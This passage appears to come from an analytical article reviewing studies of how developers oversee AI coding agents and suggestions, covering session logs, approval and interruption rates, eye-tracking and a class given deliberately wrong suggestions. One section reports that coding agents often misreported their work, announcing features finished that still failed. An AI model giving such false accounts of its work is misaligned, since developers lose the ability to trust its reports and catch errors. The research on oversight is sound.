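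The comparison has weaknesses, though. The combined rate for all three modes is only 0.11, which implies that vibe coding supplied at most about 5% of the added lines, so its rate is based on relatively little code. Vibe-coded commits also fixed more warnings, which suggests that they touched more security-related code. In the September data, a single rule about how projects refer to outside automation scripts produced a third of the new warnings.

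### Approval and interruption as users gain experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers far more sessions than SWE-chat, including private work, but outsiders can't inspect the data. McCain and colleagues found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of them, compared with over 40% among people who had reached 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns at around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced users.

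Anthropic explains this as a change of strategy, in which new users approve each action beforehand while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. It takes the extra interruptions as a sign of "some form of active monitoring".

This is plausible, but interruptions could rise without any increase in monitoring. A developer who approves actions one by one can refuse an unwanted action, but has to interrupt the agent to stop it when approval is automatic. Unless refusals are counted too, some of the rise may only reflect developers interrupting actions they would previously have refused. Anthropic adds that experienced users may simply take on harder tasks.

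Experienced users may also have been more willing to trust an agent from the start, since they were heavy users. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them five months later, so someone had to start about five sessions a day to reach 750.

The reasons for interrupting suggest that many interruptions have little to do with reading code. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 of them into groups.

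| Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| They wanted to take the next step themselves, such as testing | 7% |
| To change the requirements | 5% |

Only the first group is likely to include many people who had found a mistake in the code, and they could equally have found it by reading the agent's description of its plan.

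Developers may intervene less because the agent makes fewer mistakes, so a drop in interventions doesn't necessarily mean worse oversight. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

Approving an action is also weak evidence of reading. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion*, a newsletter article, reports a 93% approval rate for agent permissions. Like a high acceptance rate for inline suggestions, that figure doesn't show whether developers read what they approved.

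### Why the two studies disagree about agent stops

Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, especially on complex tasks. In SWE-chat, users interrupted more often than Claude Code stopped to ask. Baumann and colleagues call the gap surprising, and neither study explains it.

The most likely cause is a difference in what counts as a stop. SWE-chat illustrates agent stops with AskUserQuestion, a tool that shows the user a question with possible answers. If the researchers counted only calls to this tool, they missed every question Claude asked in ordinary reply text. The September logs contain 8,601 such calls and about 229,000 prompts across all agents, or nearly four calls per 100 prompts. That is close to the reported stop rate, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it.

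Anthropic's count seems to be broader, because it includes requests that an agent can make in plain text. Anthropic had Claude identify the reasons for stopping, which include requests for test results or other diagnostic information (21%), passwords or access (12%) and approval (11%).

Plans may widen the gap further. Claude Code can present a plan to the user before changing any files. In SWE-chat, 14.7% of interrupted turns ended with the agent presenting a plan, although presenting plans accounts for only 0.1% of tool calls. SWE-chat may count a rejected plan as an interruption, while Anthropic would count it as Claude stopping for approval.

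The two groups of users also differ, since SWE-chat covers only developers who publish their logs. Counting the plain-text questions in SWE-chat's transcripts could test the first explanation.

### Requests for the AI to check its own work

In *Programming by Chat*, Tang, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied what developers ask for in their messages. They collected 11,579 Cursor and Copilot sessions by 899 developers from September 2024 to March 2026. The developers used SpecStory, a tool that automatically saves chats as files in the project, and had published those files on GitHub. A language model labelled all 74,998 messages, and a message could have more than one label.

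| What the developer does | Share of messages |
|---|---|
| Reports a failure | 24.0% |
| Asks how the project or its code works | 8.2% |
| Tells the AI to continue | 5.5% |
| Asks the AI to review code | 2.7% |
| Confirms that something worked | 2.7% |
| Asks the AI to inspect a program run or test results | 1.3% |

The two kinds of validation request, which ask the AI to check something, together make up 4.0% of messages. This figure doesn't measure how much code developers checked, because it leaves out the checking they did themselves. The saved chats also don't consistently record whether developers accepted or rejected an edit, so someone who read every diff and clicked "accept" could appear to have checked nothing.

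Developers reported failures six times as often as they requested validation. In most of these reports, they described a symptom, such as a table that doesn't update until the page reloads, or pasted an error message. They rarely named a cause in the code. Even when they wanted to understand a project, they asked mostly about its behaviour and seldom about particular pieces of code. This pattern is consistent with developers running the program and reporting what they see, though a developer who had read the code might also describe only the symptom to save typing.

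*Programming by Chat* warns that when developers leave diagnosis, explanation and checking to the same AI, that AI may become the only judge of its own code. The same risk arises when an agent writes the tests for its own code.

### False reports that developers caught

Agents' reports about their own work are often wrong. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) searched 20,574 sessions for misalignment, defined as a breakdown that becomes visible when the developer objects. A language model found 16,118 episodes, and human reviewers judged 93% of a sample to be genuine. In 22.6% of the episodes, the agent had misreported its work, for example by announcing that a feature was finished when, according to the developer's next message, it still failed.

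Developers caught about 3,600 false reports. The study can't show how many they missed, because a false report that nobody challenges doesn't count as an episode. The share of episodes with a false report grew between February 2025 and April 2026, even as misalignment became less common overall.

The paper also reports that 91.5% of visible resolutions came after the developer pushed back. This is weak evidence that human oversight is necessary, because the definition excludes mistakes that an agent notices and fixes before the developer objects, which makes a high figure almost inevitable. Only 9.3% of episodes have a visible resolution in the log. In the rest, the developer may have fixed the problem by hand, moved on without confirming the repair, or given up.

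The data also omits corrections that developers make in their editor without mentioning them. The researchers expect this to hide small coding errors in particular, so the logs may show the least oversight for the developers who read most carefully.

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* takes 5,785 of its sessions from SWE-chat, so the two studies are not independent. The overlap shows how much the measured rates depend on definitions. In command-line sessions, most of them from SWE-chat, *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* found about five episodes of misalignment per 100 user turns. SWE-chat's own classifier found pushback after 39 to 46 of every 100 turns in Claude Code. One episode can include several objections, and a user's change of mind counts as pushback but not necessarily as misalignment.

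### Logs from agents that run in the cloud

*AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026), the newest and largest public collection, avoids one of SWE-chat's main biases because developers did not have to install anything or opt in. It contains 635,886 sessions from agents that run on GitHub's servers, nearly all from Copilot, across 40,565 projects from May 2025 to September 2026. GitHub displays these logs for public projects, so the collection includes sessions that failed or whose changes nobody merged.

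In these sessions, the developer assigns a task and the agent works alone until it opens or updates a pull request, so oversight appears mainly after that point. The sessions belong to 363,624 tasks, an average of 1.7 sessions per task, so developers often sent the agent back for more work. Comments on pull requests started 29.5% of sessions, and reviews started another 12.8%.

A reviewer who requests a change has at least responded to the agent's work, but may not have read it, since many requests don't require that. In one example from Richards and colleagues, the developer's second request was to resolve merge conflicts, which arise when two people's changes overlap. GitHub reports these conflicts automatically. The researchers haven't yet analysed how closely the comments engage with the code, but they could, because their logs include the prompts. Two other recent collections they describe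 don't allow this analysis. One was released without its prompts, and Microsoft published only totals from its 13.5 million Copilot conversations.

### One log that fits two developers

Suppose a developer asks an agent to add a button that exports a shop's orders to a spreadsheet. The session leaves this invented log.

| Time | Log entry |
|---|---|
| 0:00 | User asks for the export button |
| 0:05–3:40 | Agent reads four files, writes 84 lines, runs the tests and reports success |
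| 9:10 | User reports that refunded orders are missing |
| 9:15–10:30 | Agent replaces one line and reports success |
| 13:00 | User asks the agent to commit the change |

A careful reader could have produced this log. They spend the first gap reading the diff and notice a condition that selects only paid orders. They also see the export's 1,000-order limit, but leave it alone because the shop has only 300 orders. In the second gap, they read the corrected line and the code around it.

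Someone who never opened a file could do the same by clicking the new button, comparing the spreadsheet with the orders page and finding that the refunds are missing. After the repair, they could export the orders again and see that the refunds are there. But they wouldn't find out about the 1,000-order limit until the shop passed it and the newest orders went missing.

Every measure is the same for both sessions. Each has no interruptions, and the user pushes back after one of three turns. Of the 85 lines the agent wrote, 84 reach the commit, a coding efficiency of 99%. SWE-chat would class both sessions as vibe coding because its modes depend on who wrote the code, regardless of who read it.

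The first gap lasts five and a half minutes. At the comfortable pace that Su and colleagues used, reading 84 lines of eight tokens each would take two to four minutes, so a full reading is possible. Like response times, such gaps can rule out a full reading but can't confirm one. SWE-chat's measure of session time leaves out any period longer than two minutes in which the log records no activity by the user or the agent. It would leave out both gaps here, and with them all the reading the first developer did.

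### Signs of oversight that don't require reading code

| Sign in the log | How it can arise without reading code |
|---|---|
| Approved action | The developer approves every request out of habit |
| Interruption | The agent is slow, or its plan is wrong |
| Failure report | The program crashes or shows a wrong result |
| Correction | The page looks wrong, or the developer has changed their mind |
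| Request for a review | The agent does the reading |
| Successful test run | The agent runs the tests and reports the result |
| Deleted agent code | The developer discards a whole attempt because it doesn't work |

Several of these are still useful checks. A developer who tries the program and reports a failure has tested it, and stopping an agent before it runs a dangerous command can prevent damage. But counting these actions can't measure how much code anyone read.

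The content of a prompt is better evidence of whether a developer has looked at the code. A developer who asks why a loop copies a list on every pass has probably looked at the loop, but one who says the page is slow may not have. SWE-chat classes both kinds of remark as pushback, so its published rates don't separate them. Researchers could relabel the prompts to count remarks about details visible only in the code, although a developer might have copied such a remark from an automatic reviewer.

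Rewriting an agent's lines by hand is another good sign of oversight, as it is with inline suggestions, but it doesn't show whether the developer checked the lines committed unchanged.

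## Whether longer looking means better checking

Looking time indicates how well people check code only if those who look longer also find more errors. Researchers have tested this link since at least 2006, mostly on human-written code, and it is weak. People who find a bug go back over the code more than people who miss it, but they don't clearly spend more time looking at the code. For AI suggestions, the most direct evidence comes from a class in which researchers planted wrong suggestions and logged which ones the students accepted.

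### A slow first scan

In *Analyzing Individual Performance of Source Code Review Using Reviewers’ Eye Movement*, Uwano, Nakamura and colleagues (2006) asked five graduate students to review six C programs of 12 to 23 lines. Each program had one logical defect, such as a loop condition of `i < n` that should have been `i <= n`. The students knew there was exactly one defect and had five minutes per program to find it. If they named the wrong defect, they kept looking.

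Most reviews began with a quick reading of the whole program, which Uwano and colleagues call a scan. The students looked at 72.8% of the lines in the first 30% of the review time. The researchers then measured how long each student took to look at 80% of the lines. When this first scan took less than 0.8 times the average, the student needed up to 2.5 times the average time to find the defect. After slower scans, students tended to find the defect faster than average.

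The result rests on 27 usable reviews by five people, and the paper gives no correlation coefficient, so one or two hasty readers could account for much of it. However, the scan is part of the time it takes to find the defect, so a slower scan should by itself make the total longer. The students' slower scans instead went with shorter totals, which counts in the result's favour.

Sharif, Falcone and Maletic (2012), in *An eye-tracking study on the role of scan time*, found that experts performed better than novices and had shorter scan times. A slow first scan may therefore help a given reader, even though the readers who scan longer than others may mostly be the less experienced ones.

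### Looking at the faulty line and missing it

Short programs with a known number of defects are an easy test. Smith, Wallace and colleagues (2025), in *Human Attention During Localization of Memory Bugs in C Programs*, used real bugs from OpenSSL, Redis and Sway, open-source programs of 50,000 to 1.4 million lines. Eleven students with C experience each tried to locate up to six bugs. For each bug, they read the report, then searched the code for up to 30 minutes without running it. Only about a fifth of their answers named the right line for the right reason.

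The researchers graded each location from 1 to 5. The table compares attempts that found the bug or came close (4 or 5) with attempts that went wrong (1 or 2).

| Average per attempt | Found or close | Wrong | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of fixations | 982 | 831 | 0.284 |
| Length of a fixation | 443 ms | 416 ms | 0.161 |
| Different lines read | 175 | 204 | 0.255 |
| Different functions read | 22 | 31 | 0.320 |
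| Regression rate (looking back) | 57.8 | 47.5 | 0.006 |
| Distance between fixations | 126.9 pixels | 141.5 pixels | 0.003 |

Multiplying the first two rows gives roughly seven minutes of looking for the better attempts and six for the others. That difference could easily be chance, though a larger study might confirm it. The groups differed more clearly in how they looked. Those who did well went back over code more often and made shorter eye movements, which gives some support to the idea that short saccades indicate careful reading.

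Many of the people who failed to find a bug had looked at a faulty line. One participant who found an overflow bug in Redis first looked at the faulty line after about seven minutes, then took another eleven minutes to read other code and write the answer. Another participant, who missed the same bug, also looked at faulty lines, but more briefly, and blamed something else. An eye tracker would record that both participants looked at the faulty code.

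Going back to a faulty line may help people see what is wrong with it, but people also go back to lines they already suspect. Extra time on the line can therefore be a result of noticing the fault as well as a cause. It is similarly unclear whether watching an agent raised developers' understanding scores or the other way round. Smith and colleagues add that some participants did worse overall, so part of the difference may come from skill.

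Daydreaming doesn't seem to explain the failures. Every five minutes, a pop-up asked participants what they had just been thinking about, and in 88% of answers they said they were focused on the task. Their confidence in the bug location they gave correlated moderately with its accuracy (0.46), but their confidence in their explanation of the bug had almost no correlation with the explanation's accuracy (0.07). A developer's sense of having understood code may be a similarly poor guide to whether they have.

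### Wrong suggestions in a programming class

Hutchison and colleagues tested attention to AI suggestions in a first-year Java course at Temple University. The analysis covers 55 students and excludes one whose average response time was extremely long. The students had an hour for the rainfall problem, a standard exercise in averaging a series of readings. They worked in VS Code with Clover, an assistant that was built for the study and used Google's Gemini 3. Clover suggested one line at a time whenever they paused.

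Some of Clover's suggestions were attention checks that were wrong for what the student was doing. For example, a student who needed `count++` to increase a counter might see `count--`, which decreases it. Students failed the check if they accepted the line. They did not know that some suggestions were deliberately wrong, and their course credit did not depend on how well they did.

Whether a student "accepted" a line depends on what happened next. On average, each student's suggestions ended as follows.

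| Outcome | Suggestions per student | Counts as |
|---|---|---|
| Tab pressed, line left alone | 17.1 | Accepted |
| Line typed out by hand | 1.3 | Accepted |
| Tab pressed, line edited at once | 17.7 | Rejected |
| Tab pressed, line deleted at once | 0.6 | Rejected |
| Ignored | 36.3 | Rejected |

These averages add up to 73 suggestions, of which students accepted 25%. If every press of the tab key had counted as an acceptance, the rate would have been 48%. The definition also affects the attention checks. A student who pressed tab on `count--` and immediately changed it to `count++` passed, even if they hadn't read the line first. A student who made the same correction five minutes later failed, although that could be deferred verification working as intended.

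The study's main results are rank correlations, which range from −1 to 1 and measure how consistently students who rank higher on one variable also rank higher on another.

| Measures compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Tab acceptance rate and failed checks | 0.73 |
| Average response time and failed checks | −0.26 |
| Average response time and tab acceptance rate | −0.47 |
| Average response time and tests passed | −0.17 |
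| Failed checks and tests passed | −0.17 |
| Program runs and tests passed | 0.26 |

Students who pressed tab more often failed far more checks (correlation 0.73, rough 95% interval 0.58 to 0.83). Those who took longer to respond failed somewhat fewer (−0.26, interval −0.49 to 0.01), but with 55 students this result falls just short of the usual threshold for significance. Their programs also passed slightly fewer tests (−0.17). Hutchison and colleagues contradict this last result in their discussion, where they write that longer times went with slightly better task performance.

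The correlations with tests passed are hard to interpret because nearly every student passed all of the tests or none, which makes the score close to a yes-or-no measure of whether the student finished. Twenty-two of the 55 students passed all 26 tests, and the overall average was 10.4, the same as if the other 33 had scored zero. A student who rejected every planted line but whose program was missing a bracket could score the same as one who wrote almost nothing.

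Students who ran the program more often tended to fail more attention checks but also to pass more tests. Some may have accepted lines quickly and relied on the tests to find mistakes. Testing is a real way to check code, but students who relied on it this way would still fail the attention checks.

### Why 12.2 seconds is not reading time

Hutchison and colleagues found that students took 12.2 seconds on average to respond to a suggestion. They call this "dwell time", but they did not track gaze. Reading a line of ten tokens takes two to three and a half seconds at the comfortable pace that Su and colleagues used, so a student could have read such a line three to six times before responding. Alakmeh and colleagues, who did record gaze, found that developers looked at a suggestion for about 0.9 seconds.

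Students probably spent most of the 12.2 seconds on something other than looking at the suggestion. Clover made suggestions when a student stopped typing, and students often stop typing to think. If a student reread the exercise for half a minute before typing again, the response time for the suggestion was at least 30 seconds, whether or not they had looked at it.

Students ignored half of the suggestions, so the times for these had a large influence on the average. If students took 20 seconds to move on from each suggestion they ignored and 4.5 seconds to respond to each of the others, the average would be 12.2 seconds. These two times are invented, but with any similar split, the published average would describe neither group.

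It would also mean that students who press tab more often have shorter average response times, even if they read each suggestion for as long as everyone else, because their averages include fewer long pauses. These students also fail more checks, so this could explain the whole link between response time and failed checks.

The published correlations allow a rough test of this, which is not in the paper. A partial correlation estimates how two measures are related among people who are alike on a third. With tab acceptance held constant, the partial correlation between response time and failed checks is:

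(−0.26 − 0.73 × −0.47) / √((1 − 0.73²)(1 − 0.47²)) = 0.14

The sign has changed, and 0.14 is too small to distinguish from zero in a group of 55. There is therefore no evidence that, among students who pressed tab equally often, slower students caught more of the planted lines. This calculation depends on the −0.47, and the paper gives exactly the same figure for response time and the number of program runs, so one of the two may be a copying mistake. If the true value were closer to zero than about −0.36, a small benefit of slower responses would remain.

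### How much of the 0.73 is built in

The strong correlation between tab presses and failed checks does not by itself show that students who accept more suggestions read less carefully. The two would be almost perfectly correlated even in a class where nobody read any of the suggestions. A student who pressed tab on a random 10% of suggestions would accept about 10% of the planted ones, and a student who pressed it on 80% would accept about 80% of them.

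The same result would appear in a class of careful readers who were equally good at telling good lines from bad but differed in how sure they wanted to be before pressing tab. We therefore can't conclude from the 0.73 that frequent acceptors pay less attention. The figure is also slightly inflated because the tab acceptance rate includes the planted suggestions, so each planted suggestion a student accepts with tab raises both measures.

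Signal detection theory, a standard method for analysing yes-or-no decisions, separates a person's willingness to say yes from their ability to tell the two cases apart. The example below applies it to Clover's measures using invented students, so its results are not findings by Hutchison and colleagues. Each student sees 60 ordinary suggestions and 10 planted ones.

| Student | Ordinary lines accepted | Planted lines accepted | Overall acceptance | Discrimination (d′) | Reluctance (c) |
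|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 27 (45%) | 1 (10%) | 40% | 1.16 | 0.70 |
| Ben | 24 (40%) | 4 (40%) | 40% | 0 | 0.25 |
| Chloe | 48 (80%) | 4 (40%) | 74% | 1.09 | −0.29 |

The theory assumes that each suggestion gives the student an impression of how right it looks. Impressions vary, and for both kinds of suggestion they follow a bell curve of the same width. If the student can tell the two kinds apart, the curve for ordinary suggestions lies higher. The student accepts whatever looks better than some personal threshold. Discrimination, d′, is the distance between the two curves, and c is the position of the threshold relative to the point halfway between them:

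d′ = z(ordinary share accepted) − z(planted share accepted)

c = −½ × [z(ordinary share accepted) + z(planted share accepted)]

Here z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. For Ana, z(0.45) is −0.126 and z(0.10) is −1.282, so d′ is 1.16.

Ana and Ben accept the same number of suggestions, so a company looking at acceptance rates would see no difference between them. But Ana accepts only one planted line, while Ben accepts planted lines as readily as ordinary ones. Although Chloe fails as many checks as Ben, she tells good lines from bad almost as well as Ana does and is just much more willing to accept suggestions. Her failures could do as much damage to a program as Ben's, but a warning to slow down might help her, whereas he might need to learn to recognise the mistakes.

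The method is limited because ordinary suggestions can be wrong too, and students sometimes reject correct ones because they have a different plan. Ten checks are also a small sample for judging one person. If Ana accepted a second planted line, her d′ would drop from 1.16 to 0.72, so scores like these are better suited to comparing groups of students.

Clover records which suggestions were planted, so researchers should be able to do the calculation from its logs. They could then test whether students who take longer to respond are better at telling planted suggestions from the others, which is much closer to the original question than whether they fail fewer checks.

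Even a d′ of zero doesn't show that Ben wasn't reading, because he may have studied every line without understanding it. *I Would Have Written My Code Differently* (Zi, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that beginners struggle to understand code from language models, and the Temple students were only in their second programming course.

### Care, confusion and difficulty

Suppose a developer looks at `if s` in the earlier `exam_average` function for four seconds. They may be checking whether the condition skips scores of zero, which it does. They may not know what `if s` means in Python. Or they may understand the line and be working out how it affects the division at the end. An eye tracker would record four seconds in each case, but only the developer checking for zeros is close to finding the skipped zeros.

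Looking times are still harder to compare when developers differ in experience. Aljehane, Sharif and Maletic (2023), in *Studying Developer Eye Movements to Measure Cognitive Workload and Visual Effort*, found that novices made more fixations and looked at code for longer than experts. The novices' pupils also widened more, which the researchers take as a sign of greater mental effort. Ranking code reviewers by looking time might therefore put the least experienced first.

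Burelli and colleagues in Bari and Copenhagen directly compared gaze with the quality of people's work. Sixty students each wrote two Java programs from diagrams, one with ChatGPT and one without. Average fixation length was practically the same with and without AI. It also had no clear association with program quality at the start, middle or end of the task, though the estimates were too uncertain to rule one out. The statistical model for the number of fixations produced no usable results.

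Students who blinked more in the middle of the task were less likely to produce a good program with AI, but more likely to produce one without it. These opposite results make it unwise to take the result with AI as a sign that close reading helps, even though people usually blink less when they read something demanding.

Students who reported high effort had about 0.37 times the odds of a good result, whether or not they used AI. They probably worked harder because they found the task difficult. Developers could likewise look longer at code because they find it difficult.

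These results provide little evidence about checking itself. Burelli and colleagues did not separate looks at ChatGPT's code from looks at the diagrams or the student's own code. They scored programs with a grading scheme because none compiled and passed the prepared tests. A student could score well by implementing more of the design, even without finding any errors in ChatGPT's code.

Mohamed, Parvin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Prompt: How Novices Engage with AI During Code Summarization*, tracked novices' eyes as they summarized code. (Qiao and colleagues' study of agent users has the same main title but is unrelated.) AI help changed which parts of the code they looked at and how often, including loops, method calls and the arguments passed to methods. Their summaries became longer, but the quality did not change significantly in either human ratings or automatic scores. The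 less experienced novices tended to ask the AI for a finished summary, while others asked it to clarify the code or evaluate a summary they had written.

Observational studies can't fully show whether developers look at code longer because they are checking it carefully or because it is hard to understand. Experiments that change how people look at the same code separate these explanations better, and a few come close to doing so fully.

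| Study | What the researchers changed | Effect on looking | Effect on results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | Told participants Copilot wrote the code | 23% more fixation time | 58% of errors repaired, up from 45% |
| Yabesi and colleagues | Marked a bug fix as high priority | 15% more fixation time | 70% correct decisions, up from 63% (not significant) |
| *GazePrinter* | Showed novices where an expert had looked | Reading order closer to the expert's | Slightly worse (not significant) |

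*GazePrinter* (2026) tested a tool that displays an expert's gaze in the code editor. Half of 40 novice Java programmers used it to explore an unfamiliar project. Compared with those without the tool, they read the code in an order more like the expert's, but took longer and did slightly worse on the tasks. An expert probably looks at certain lines because of what they already know, and a novice doesn't gain that knowledge by following the expert's gaze.

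In the studies by Tang and colleagues and Yabesi and colleagues, longer looking went with better results, which gives some support to the idea that getting people to look longer helps. But knowing that an AI wrote the code may also make people more suspicious, and participants who knew about Copilot used it more for repairs. Either could improve the results even if looking longer had no effect.

### Who took part and what was at stake

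Many of these studies are too small to detect a modest link. If the true correlation between response time and failed checks were −0.26, researchers would need about 115 students to have an 80% chance of finding it, roughly twice as many as took part. Gaze studies are often smaller. Willis, Alarcon and Lee compared ten experts with ten novices and found a significant difference in the number of fixations. However, a sample of that size can reliably detect only large differences, so a null result would have been weak evidence that the groups did not differ.

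Most participants were students. Burelli and colleagues found no sign that AI affected their measurements differently for undergraduates and graduates, and they cite earlier evidence that students and professionals may differ less than expected. But a doctoral student is much more like an undergraduate than like someone who has maintained the same software for ten years. The gap that Aljehane and colleagues found between novices and experts is a good reason not to apply students' looking times to professionals.

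People may also read more carefully when they know someone is recording them. Burelli and colleagues gave participants time to get used to the sensors and breaks between tasks, which may reduce this effect but can't remove it. Moving the study into a company doesn't remove it either. Brandebusemeyer, Schimmer and Arnrich (2026), in *Developers' Experience with Generative AI*, recruited professional developers at two offices of the software company SAP. They recorded screens, typing and mouse movements only in sessions with an experimenter, using tasks from a standard benchmark. On normal workdays between these sessions, the developers wore a wristband sensor and described their work in questionnaires.

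Participants' expectations also matter. Uwano and colleagues' students knew that every program had one defect, and Smith and colleagues' participants started with a report of the bug's symptoms, so both groups could keep looking until they found a defect. A developer reading an AI's suggestion usually doesn't know whether it has a defect, and may have seen twenty good suggestions in a row. The Temple study is more realistic in this respect because its students had no warning that Clover would mislead them.

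Those students also had little to lose. A wrong line of code could waste some of their time, but it couldn't lower their grade, delete a customer's data or cause a server failure that they had to fix at night. People probably check less when the stakes are low and more when they are being watched. Nobody has measured either effect on how people read AI-written code, so there is no reason to assume that the two cancel out.
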